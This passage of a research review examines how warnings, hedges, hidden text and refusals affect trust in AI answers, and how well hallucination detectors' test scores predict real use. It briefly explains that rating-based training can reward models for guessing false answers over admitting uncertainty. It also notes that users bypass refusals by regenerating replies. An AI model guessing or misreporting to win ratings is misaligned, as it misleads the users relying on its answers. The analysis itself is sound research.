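Participants still ranked the version with written reasons as the most useful. They also opened the documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers versus 12 with the two-color version. The evidence for that difference is weak, but the difference is consistent with some participants' comments that the explanations saved them effort. An operator who chose a design by asking users would have picked the one with explanations, which took more work to build and gave no measurable gain.

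The conditions suited highlighting because the detector had missed none of the planted errors and the source was one click away. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues reversed the detector's labels on 10 of 20 answers. People answered 78.6% of the questions correctly when the labels were reversed and 90.0% when they were not. The lower score is almost the same as the score with no highlights, so wrong labels may have removed the benefit. However, the two sets had different questions, and everyone did this part last, when they may have been tired.

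*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes a more lifelike experiment. Participants chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. The search tool, built on GPT-3.5, tended to get one car's cargo space wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up, and people often relied on its errors. In a second experiment, color-coded highlights on doubtful facts helped people spot errors substantially more often, and their decisions improved.

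Yet highlighting had the least effect of the three aids that Bo and colleagues tested, probably because it marked individual words that the model had been uncertain about. A reader can look up a doubtful cargo figure, but a model can be uncertain about which word to use even when the fact is not in doubt. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." The word "physicist" is correct but gets a moderate uncertainty score because it is a less predictable choice. The error is the year, which should be 1903. They argue that users need a score for each claim, though their experiments test the scores and not how readers use them.

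### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on uncertain words.

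| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

A useful warning would lower agreement with wrong answers more than agreement with right ones. None of the three displays did this, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Shading words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. This may be because when only a few words are shaded, the rest of the answer looks well supported.

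People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% in the group with no uncertainty information. The diagram was supposed to show people where to check, but many seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarized all the key information.

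The scores came from the model's own estimates, which are often too confident, so better scores might have helped more. The three displays also differed in format (a bar, a diagram and colored text), so some of the effects may come from that rather than the level of detail.

### When the model hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on the detector. Participants watched recordings of a puzzle task in which a person described a piece and an AI picked one and placed it. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to decide from the AI's message whether to accept the move. Only about 36% of the moves were right.

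One group read the AI's original messages. A second read messages that also described the chosen piece precisely. Two more groups read those fuller messages with doubts added about some moves. For one of these groups, the researchers used the answer key to add doubts to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added doubts wherever the model's own uncertainty score was high.

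| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With a precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges placed with the answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's score | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description alone helped a lot, because they could compare it with the instruction. Hedges on wrong moves helped further, making people judge the moves about as well as another group who could see the board. But they still accepted 34% of the wrong moves with a hedge.

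Hedges based on the model's score lowered acceptance of right moves more than acceptance of wrong ones, although neither change was statistically significant. Of the 42 moves that got a hedge, 29 were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedging 42 at random would have caught about 27. In effect, Poelitz and colleagues compared a perfect detector with one that did little better than chance, using the same warning text for both.

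Participants judged recordings and their choices had no consequences, so people with something at stake may behave differently. Accounts also differ on an earlier experiment, from 2024, that tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but...". Poelitz and colleagues report that the phrase made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy, while Villavicencio and colleagues report that it reduced reliance on wrong answers. Both could be true if people also rejected more right answers.

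### Links and visible contradictions

A system can also help readers judge an answer without flagging anything. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

Without an explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. A warning should have this effect, and the links achieved it without a detector. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

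However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% of the time if they didn't. Part of that difference may be because careful people are more likely to click.

Most people who opened a link still got the question wrong, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. But Kim and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot. Checking an opening time against the archive's page should be much easier.

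Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so those questions may have been easier. Still, rewriting a suspect answer could make its error harder to notice if the rewrite removes the contradiction but keeps the false claim.

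### Do false alarms teach people to ignore flags?

After enough false alarms, people may stop responding to any alarm, a problem known as alarm fatigue. This could happen at the archive, where six of every seven flags are false when only 2% of drafts are unsupported. *ConceptRM* (2026) says that trivial or mistaken comments from AI code-review tools cause fatigue and waste time, but it relies on earlier work for this claim and doesn't measure the effect.

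None of the experiments described here tested for alarm fatigue. To do that, researchers would have to show the same people flags over days or weeks, vary the share that are false, and record whether people keep checking. The puzzle study took each participant only about 24 minutes.

The worry that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings is much older for public weather warnings than for AI, and the weather research is mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) cites one study in which the local share of false alarms predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. It cites another that concluded fears of this "cry-wolf" effect may be exaggerated.

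People also need to find out which flags were false before they can learn to distrust them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five questions with an AI assistant. If participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, a consistently right assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people hadn't learned which assistant to trust.

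Jones and colleagues studied trust in an assistant rather than in flags, but their result suggests that staff who check many flagged answers are most at risk of alarm fatigue. A staff member who checks thirty a day will soon notice that most of them are fine, while a visitor who asks the archive one question will rarely find out whether a flag was right.

In the short run, false alarms seem to have the opposite effect, because people believe them and reject correct answers. In the puzzle study, people accepted a group of correct moves 87% of the time when the message had no hedge, but only 49% of the time when the model's score wrongly added one. There were only 13 such moves, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

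### Do people trust whatever has no flag?

Flags may also make unflagged text look safer than it is, which researchers call the implied truth effect. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), which presents a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, warns that readers may assume text without a highlight has no problems. The archive's readers could therefore put too much trust in the 20 unsupported answers that its detector misses.

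There is some evidence of this effect with images. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labels on AI-generated images made participants more susceptible to unlabeled misleading images that were not made by AI. Participants may have assumed that the platform labels everything false, or the labels may have drawn their attention to AI. An earlier study of AI labels on news headlines found no such effect.

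For AI answers, the puzzle study gives weak evidence that hedging some answers can make people either more or less likely to accept wrong answers that have no hedge. When the model's score determined which moves to hedge, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves without a hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves when nothing was hedged. But when the researchers chose which moves to hedge, acceptance of the wrong moves without a hedge fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because seeing some hedges made people more careful in general.

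Even a strong implied truth effect matters less if the detector misses little. Let $d$ be the share of unsupported answers that the detector catches, as before. If a flag lowers acceptance of an unsupported answer by $x$ and the absence of a flag raises it by $y$, then flags reduce the number of unsupported answers accepted only if

$$d\,x > (1-d)\,y$$

Suppose visitors would accept 80 of 100 unsupported answers if none were flagged. With flags, they accept 60% of flagged answers and all unflagged ones, so $x$ and $y$ are both 0.2. If the detector flags 80 of the 100, visitors accept 48 flagged and 20 unflagged answers, or 68 in total. If it flags only 30, they accept 18 flagged and 70 unflagged answers, or 88 in total, so the archive would do better without flags.

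One remedy is to mark what the system could confirm as well as what it couldn't. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) compared a plain AI label with an indicator based on how much of a passage had verified evidence. The indicator produced the largest difference between people's ratings of true and made-up passages. The archive could put a link after every sentence that its pages support, so the missing link after "Entry is free" would be noticeable. In the Theta experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had gone against an answer because it had no sources.

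### Leaving the choice to the user

The best argument for warnings is that visitors know their own circumstances. Someone who lives around the corner can ignore a warning about the opening hours, while someone planning a four-hour journey can phone first. The archive can't tell which visitor is asking, but a warning lets both see the answer and decide whether to rely on it.

Warning people about a suspect answer only works if they check it, and many say they don't check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. Both surveys concern AI output in general, and people may check flagged answers more often.

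An organization also cannot count on a warning to shift responsibility to the user. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the airline's website.

Checks also have to expose the error. In the earlier example, visitors checked 30% of the flagged answers, caught every error they checked, and accepted 76 of the 100 unsupported answers. In the Theta experiment, only 37% of the people who opened a link found the error. At that rate, the visitors would accept about 91 unsupported answers. If the system withheld every flagged answer, they would accept 20.

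## How do people react when content is withheld?

People seem to accept an answer with its doubtful parts removed, but they dislike getting no answer. In one experiment, readers trusted an AI system more when it hid false details than when it highlighted them. In another, people were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. This is a problem for anyone who uses satisfaction ratings to train or choose a model. Researchers know much less about where people turn after a refusal.

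### Hiding doubtful details

Most research on warnings leaves the doubtful text on the screen. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested what happens when it disappears. They asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists and gave them biographies written by ChatGPT, about people almost none of them had heard of. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions. One sentence from the paper shows the differences:

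- the original: "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950";
- the original with the false part highlighted in orange;
- the original with the true part highlighted in blue;
- the false part removed: "He studied architecture [..]";
- the false part made vague: "He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s."

After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which the researchers told them to treat as accurate. At the end, they rated how trustworthy they found the system. All ratings in this table are out of 5.

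| Version | Trust | Correct judgments | Rated correctness | Rated completeness | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.22 | 78% | 3.15 | 3.45 | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 2.78 | 3.39 | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.17 | 3.61 | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.77 | 3.07 | 59% |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.78 | 3.43 | 56% |

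Both methods of hiding the false parts raised trust above all three versions that showed them. The evidence on judgments is weaker, because although both methods beat orange highlights, neither was significantly better than the unmarked original text.

Readers gave the version with gaps the lowest rating for completeness, though the differences could be due to chance. This is poor evidence that people don't mind gaps, because each group had only about 30 people, and they knew too little about the subjects to tell whether something important was missing. As Do and Geyer acknowledge, better-informed readers might have given lower ratings. For example, a regular visitor to the archive would notice if the rule about booking a seat was missing.

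### Why the test favored hiding

Do and Geyer used human labels to decide which details were false, so the removal version left out all the false details and no true ones. The average biography contained 34 details, of which about 15 (43%) were false. Readers were right to trust the removal version more.

A real detector would do worse. If, like the archive's detector, it caught 80% of the false facts and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones, it would remove 2 true facts and leave about 20 facts, 3 of them false. That is still a big improvement on the original, but readers would have no sign of where the 3 errors were and might trust the text as much as a perfect one. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of RAG answers, people's trust didn't always match the quality of what they read.

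Hiding text also made the judgments easier. The statements came from the original biographies, so a false one, such as "He moved to Paris in 1950", described something missing from the shortened version. Readers of the shortened version could reject any statement it didn't contain, while readers of the original had to doubt the claim or look it up. Because the researchers had removed every false fact and kept every true one, rejecting whatever was missing would have given a perfect score. The 86% therefore partly measures how carefully people compared the statements with the biography.

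By the same logic, people who saw orange highlights could have scored close to 100% by rejecting whatever was orange. They scored 66%, so many must have misunderstood the color or ignored it. Do and Geyer cite earlier research in which people wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes" and felt that it shouldn't show them. This particular design may be the problem, since highlights helped in some of the experiments described earlier. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), people also trusted and preferred a version that color-coded every phrase.

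To produce the vague version, the researchers tried five prompts with seven language models, chose the best combination, and still had to correct some of the results by hand, according to the extended version of *Hide or Highlight*. Replacing a false detail with vaguer wording works when the broader claim is true. If the architect never left home, "another country in the 1950s" is also false. Vague wording would rarely help the archive, because "Entry is inexpensive" has no more support than "Entry is free."

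Do and Geyer don't recommend hiding text in high-stakes systems, where people need to check the output. As a compromise, they suggest showing the hidden text when the reader moves the mouse over the gap. Most of the archive's visitors would then never see "Entry is free," but anyone curious could read it, knowing that the system doubted it.

### Refusals compared with false answers

Sometimes removing the doubtful part of an answer leaves no answer at all. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, along with replies that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Every question had a true answer, a false answer and a refusal that read "I'm unable to answer that question."

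One group got 9 true answers, 9 false ones and no refusals. Two groups got 2 refusals (11%) and 8 answers of each kind, and another two got 4 refusals (22%) and 7 of each kind. In one group at each level, the refusals came with a reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5:

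| Group | True answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | |
| 11% refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| 11% refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 22% refusals, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| 22% refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants rated false answers more than a point higher than refusals in every group that had refusals. They could tell true answers from false ones to some extent. The group without refusals rated the accuracy of true answers at 3.98 out of 5 and that of false answers at 3.06.

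A rating of 3.06 is near the middle of the scale, so participants probably found many of the false answers doubtful or partly right. Nobody told them which answers were false, so the result doesn't show that people prefer answers they know to be false. Participants also didn't need the answers for anything. Someone reading a false answer about entry fees in a survey might be satisfied with it, but would be less pleased after arriving at the archive without money to pay. Nahar and colleagues measured satisfaction before any such consequence, which is also when most products ask users for a rating.

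Participants disliked individual refusals, but this didn't clearly lower their opinion of the system as a whole. At the end, they rated it on 13 qualities, including competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and the five groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. But participants with a strong "need for cognitive closure", a preference for definite answers over uncertainty, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did.

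People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need for closure. If an operator let each user choose how often the system refuses, the people least able to spot false answers might therefore see the most of them.

### When a reason helps

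When refusals were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Even 1.91 is far below the rating for a false answer.

Nahar and colleagues tested whether reasons helped by making the system seem more certain of its decision to refuse, and found no reliable evidence of this. Repetition may explain why reasons helped less when refusals were frequent. Participants in those groups saw each of the two reasons twice in 18 questions, and the reasons may have sounded like boilerplate the second time. More specific reasons might keep helping for longer, but the experiment didn't include any.

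If the archive withheld every flagged draft, it would refuse 17% of questions, a rate between the two tested. A visitor who asks one question would see at most one refusal, so explaining the reason for it should help. Staff who use the assistant all day would see many refusals, and would probably benefit more from fewer of them than from better wording.

### Does refusing make the other answers seem more reliable?

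Nahar and colleagues found that AI systems gained no credibility by sometimes refusing to answer. Participants rated the answers these systems did give as no more accurate, and no more confident, than answers from the system that never refused. An adviser who sometimes admits not knowing may seem more believable the rest of the time, and that effect would have offset some of the loss from leaving questions unanswered.

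But participants in this experiment were right not to be impressed by the refusals. These replaced true and false answers in equal numbers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. A fair test would need a system that refuses mostly when it would have been wrong, and participants who use it long enough to notice that its other answers are reliable. Even then, many might not notice. The persuasion experiment described earlier showed that people who never learn the right answers have trouble telling a reliable assistant from an unreliable one.

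### Part of an answer or no answer

The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether people mind losing content, but the experiments measured different things. Readers in Do and Geyer's experiment lost 43% of the facts but still had about 19 true ones, which was plenty for a short biography, while participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment got nothing when the system refused to answer.

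The two experiments also asked people to rate different things. Do and Geyer asked how much people trusted the system, while the low scores in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were for single replies. When Nahar and colleagues asked about the whole system, refusals made no clear difference. The fairer comparison is therefore between a gain in trust and no clear change, a much smaller conflict. The gain is easy to explain, since hiding text made the biographies entirely accurate, whereas refusing left the remaining answers half false.

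*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared partial and complete refusals in a single experiment, although it studied potentially harmful requests rather than unsupported answers. The 480 participants rated five kinds of reply, from a full answer to "I can't answer that." They liked the full answer best. A partial answer, with general information but no usable details, lowered positive ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered related information fell between the partial answer and the flat refusal.

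This supports the idea that what remains on the screen matters a great deal. But the partial answers were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing, so some readers may have liked them because they didn't notice. An archive that copied this approach would hide that it had no information about fees. It could instead admit the gap and still help the visitor by writing, "Our pages don't mention an entry fee. The reading room is open Tuesday to Friday, and staff there can tell you." No experiment here compares such a reply with a plain refusal when the evidence is doubtful.

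### Training and choosing models by user ratings

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Nahar and colleagues warn that such training may teach a model to guess. In their example, a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 might suspect that "State College" is wrong and still prefer it to an admission of uncertainty.

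Their own figures show how strong the incentive could be. In the group with rare, explained refusals, a true answer earned 3.77, a false one 2.99 and a refusal 1.91. A model that is right with probability $p$ would earn on average

$$3.77\,p + 2.99\,(1-p)$$

by answering. This is at least 2.99 even when $p$ is zero, so a model trained on these ratings alone should never refuse, however unsure it is. On TruthRL's scale, from −1 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one, these ratings would give a refusal about −3.8 instead of 0.

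Withholding answers could lower satisfaction even if the detector never flagged a true one. Suppose a system replaced two of the nine false answers with explained refusals and left all nine true answers alone. If people rated each kind of reply as before, average satisfaction would fall from 3.38 to 3.26, even though the system would be more reliable.

Actual training may not follow these figures so closely. In the TruthRL experiments, changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on how often models answered. Reward models' scores can also differ from users' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models, including GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often gave the lowest scores to partial answers, the kind of refusal people liked best. Some gave flat refusals their highest scores when the request had a harmful purpose. Those results concern safety, where developers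 deliberately reward refusing, and they don't show how the same models would score a refusal due to missing evidence.

Choosing between finished models by popularity raises the same problem. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. Models won 36% of comparisons normally but only 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. A voter sees a refusal immediately but may never find out that the other model's answer was false.

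The results also depend on what the survey asks. An archive that asked visitors to rate each reply would probably find that refusals lowered its ratings, while one that asked about the assistant as a whole might see no difference. Neither question measures how many answers were unsupported, so the archive should assess that separately. Otherwise it could see a small gain in satisfaction and miss a large increase in unsupported answers.

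### What people do after a refusal

Ratings don't show whether people leave, try again or look elsewhere. Kireyev studied leaving and trying again in real conversations with 15 models. The same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so comparing what users did next in the two cases gives an estimate of the refusal's own effect. The estimate is sound only if no other difference between the cases also affects whether users continue.

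People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway, so a simple comparison can overstate the effect of refusals. For the model Koala-13B, such a comparison suggested that refusals made users 21 percentage points less likely to write again. After adjusting for the content of the request, the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The effect also depends on the users, since refusals by GPT-4o lowered that chance by 7.6 points among general users but by only 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests.

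In one group of GPT-3.5 users, many people tried again after a refusal. Of their follow-up messages, 41% were empty, which made the model generate a new reply that often contained what it had just refused to provide. Of the follow-up messages that contained text, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further.

These users wanted risky content from older models, and many were enthusiasts testing what the models would do. The archive's visitors would probably be less persistent. But if they did retry, they would be doing by hand what a regeneration loop does automatically. In the earlier example of questions the archive's pages can't answer, 49 of 100 invented answers got past the detector within three drafts. Limiting the system's own retries won't prevent this if visitors can retry as often as they like. The archive would also have to recognize a repeated question and keep refusing to answer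 it.

Some people stop using the product altogether. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the departures, and misunderstanding a request is different from withholding a doubtful answer.

Leaving the conversation isn't always a bad outcome. A visitor who reads "Please contact the reading room" and then calls has done what the archive wanted, but a chat log would show only that the conversation ended. None of these studies followed people to their next source, so they can't show how often people replace a withheld answer with a worse one.

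We can still work out when that would cancel the benefit of withholding. Let $p$ be the share of withheld drafts that are unsupported, as before. Suppose a share $s$ of the people refused go to another source and accept what they find, and a share $e$ of those answers is unsupported. If people would also have accepted the withheld drafts, withholding reduces the number of unsupported answers they accept only when

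$$s\,e < p$$

The archive withholds 170 drafts, of which 80, or 47%, are unsupported. If 60% of the visitors whose drafts were withheld asked a general chatbot, and 30% of its answers were unsupported, they would accept about 31 unsupported answers instead of 80. With the 20 unsupported drafts that the detector missed, the total would be 51, compared with 100 if the archive withheld nothing.

When the archive's assistant already produces few unsupported drafts, withholding the flagged ones can instead increase the number of unsupported answers visitors accept. In the earlier example with 20 unsupported drafts in 1,000, the detector flags 114 drafts, of which 16 are unsupported. If all 114 visitors turned to the same chatbot, they would accept about 34 unsupported answers instead of 16. The archive can lower both $s$ and $e$ by naming a reliable source in the refusal, such as the reading room's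 phone number.

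## Does a better detector in testing mean fewer unsupported answers for users?

A detector that scores better in tests does not reliably reduce the number of unsupported answers users receive. The improvement may occur at thresholds far from the one the operator uses, depend on how researchers labelled the test answers, or disappear when the questions or the model change. Users may also ignore the flags. In live trials, offline scores have predicted some outcomes but not others. No published trial seems to have compared warnings, withholding and regeneration by randomly assigning real users to them.

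### From AUROC to the threshold in use

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks all the answers, but an operator uses a single threshold. Suppose three detectors rank the same ten answers, four unsupported (U) and six supported (S), from most to least suspect, and the archive withholds the top three.

| Detector | Withheld | Shown | AUROC | Unsupported answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | U U S | S S S U S S U | 0.58 | 2 of 7 |
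| B | U U S | U U S S S S S | 0.92 | 2 of 7 |
| C | U U U | S S S S S S U | 0.75 | 1 of 7 |

Replacing detector A with B raises AUROC from 0.58 to 0.92 but doesn't remove any more unsupported answers. B moves two unsupported answers up the list, but not into the top three, which are the ones the archive withholds. With B, withholding five answers would remove all four unsupported ones, so the archive benefits from B only if it answers fewer questions. C has a lower AUROC than B but removes more unsupported answers when the archive withholds three.

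Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had a higher AUROC than LettuceDetect-large, a program that compares the answer with its source (0.894 against 0.864), but a lower F1 at the default threshold of 0.5 (0.763 against 0.792). An operator who switched to the probe and kept that threshold would get a worse balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. Averaging the two detectors' scores raised AUROC to 0.924 and F1 to 0.820.

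### What the test labels as an error

To compute AUROC, researchers need to know which test answers are bad, and they often let a program decide. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two such programs. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, and researchers count a low score as a hallucination. The other program is a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which judges whether the answer is correct. These are results for four detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google:

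| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (hidden states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (hidden states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (agreement in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the four with one set of labels and the best with the other. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that is relative to the lower score; relative to the higher score, the drop is 31%. Since guessing would score 0.5, however, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

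The judge's labels are more accurate than ROUGE's, though far from perfect. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. They agreed that 74% of the answers the judge had marked wrong were wrong, compared with only 40% of those ROUGE had marked wrong.

ROUGE also penalizes long answers. Repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised a detector's AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964. Even with the judge's labels, the average length of several sampled answers detected Mistral's errors better than every detector in the comparison except semantic entropy, though on Llama's answers it beat only one. This may be partly because the study counts refusals as hallucinations, and "I don't know the answer to that" is longer than a one-word reply. The archive would not want a detector to flag a refusal such as "I found no information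 on entry fees."

A simple check is to test a detector on answers of similar length. When Rathmayr and colleagues did this, their probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881.

Bad labels can also make good detectors look useless. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using a standard program that labels answers by word overlap. All four scored close to chance, between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels, because the program marked about 60% of the answers correct and models of that size usually get under 30% right. The labels probably were bad, but the detectors may also have performed poorly, because three of the four compare sampled answers and a model that has learned a misconception will tend to repeat it.

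### When the error limit is strict

A detector can have a good AUROC and still be unable to meet a low error limit. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, setting thresholds on one set of questions and measuring the error rate on another. With entropy-based scores, Ministral 8B couldn't get its error rate on biomedical questions down to 15% and still answer a useful share of them. When the researchers set a stricter limit, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

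Semantic entropy can't identify wrong answers that a model gives consistently, because it is zero whenever every sampled answer has the same meaning. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions had zero entropy, and no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong. Half of its answers have zero entropy, and 75 of those 500 are wrong. Even if the detector ranks the other 500 perfectly, and the system shows only the 275 correct ones along with the 500 zero-entropy answers, 75 of the 775 answers shown are wrong, or 9.7%. No threshold gives a lower rate unless it withholds every answer. An operator couldn't see this limit from the detector's AUROC, which would be 0.83. The confidence bounds described earlier wouldn't lower the minimum error rate, but the operator could learn from them that a 5% limit is unattainable.

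Phillips and colleagues generally got better results by combining entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct. They also propose a more useful test measure, the average gap between the error limit and the error rate that results:

$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha) - \alpha|\,\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a limit between 5% and 30%, and $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ is the error rate on new questions when the threshold is set for that limit. An operator should also check whether the error rate is above or below the limit, because the measure counts a 3-point gap the same in either direction.

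### When the questions change

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. The score was the probability that the model gave to "True". For Qwen-7B on difficult science questions, this score raised AUROC from 0.555, the result for a score based on average token probabilities, to 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the gain was smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667.

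Some models did worse with the extra check. On TruthfulQA, AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama. An AUROC of 0.363 means TinyLlama was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Results also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen-1.5B scored 0.620 with one version and 0.548 with another.

The gain on science questions is also large partly because the baseline is weak, since its score of 0.555 is barely better than chance. A stronger baseline, which added up the token probabilities instead of averaging them, often did about as well as the self-check without extra computation. Reporting only the science result against the weak baseline would make the method look much better than it is.

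A larger comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It tested 16 detectors on 17 data sets, including trivia, summaries, code and answers based on retrieved documents, and the results depended on both the task and the model. The highest scores came from detectors that could read a model's internals, but these detectors weren't reliably better than the others. The archive would learn more from a few hundred of its own labelled answers than from a detector's place in a general ranking.

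### When the model changes

Darshan and colleagues (2026) studied how often models repeat their mistakes in *The Detectability Gap*. They asked four models each question three times and looked at the questions that a model got wrong every time. A model said all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but he plays football. When asked who composed *The Mission*, a model gave different wrong answers.

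Disagreement between answers detected errors well when they varied from answer to answer (AUROC 0.80 to 0.96), but hardly at all when they were repeated (0.34 to 0.55). Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they used agreement to sort the errors into these two groups. With two other measures, one of wording and one of meaning, the gap in AUROC shrank to 0.08–0.29 but remained for every model and data set.

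Repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of a model's errors, depending on the model and the questions. On trivia questions, the share was 30% for the model Dream and 77% for the model LLaDA. A detector that caught 80% of varied errors and 20% of repeated ones would catch 62% of Dream's errors and 34% of LLaDA's. The archive could therefore lose much of its protection by switching models, even if it kept the same detector.

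The best detector may also depend on the model, but the evidence for this is thin. Mittal and Mittal ran their four detectors on trivia questions with two small models, compressed to run on a phone or laptop. For Llama-3.2-3B, a measure of word overlap between sampled answers, which takes little compute, came first with an AUROC of 0.836, while semantic entropy came last at 0.691. For Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy came first at 0.892 and word overlap third at 0.873.

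Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of detectors reverses between models. But Llama got only 12 of 200 questions right and Qwen only 5, so each AUROC is based on very few correct answers. With four detectors, a ranking at least this close to a full reversal would occur by chance one time in six. The low-compute method tied with those that use more compute, but with so few correct answers the test could miss even a large difference. The result is a good reason to include a low-compute method in the archive's own tests, but not to assume that it will do as well.

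### One test set, 944 versions

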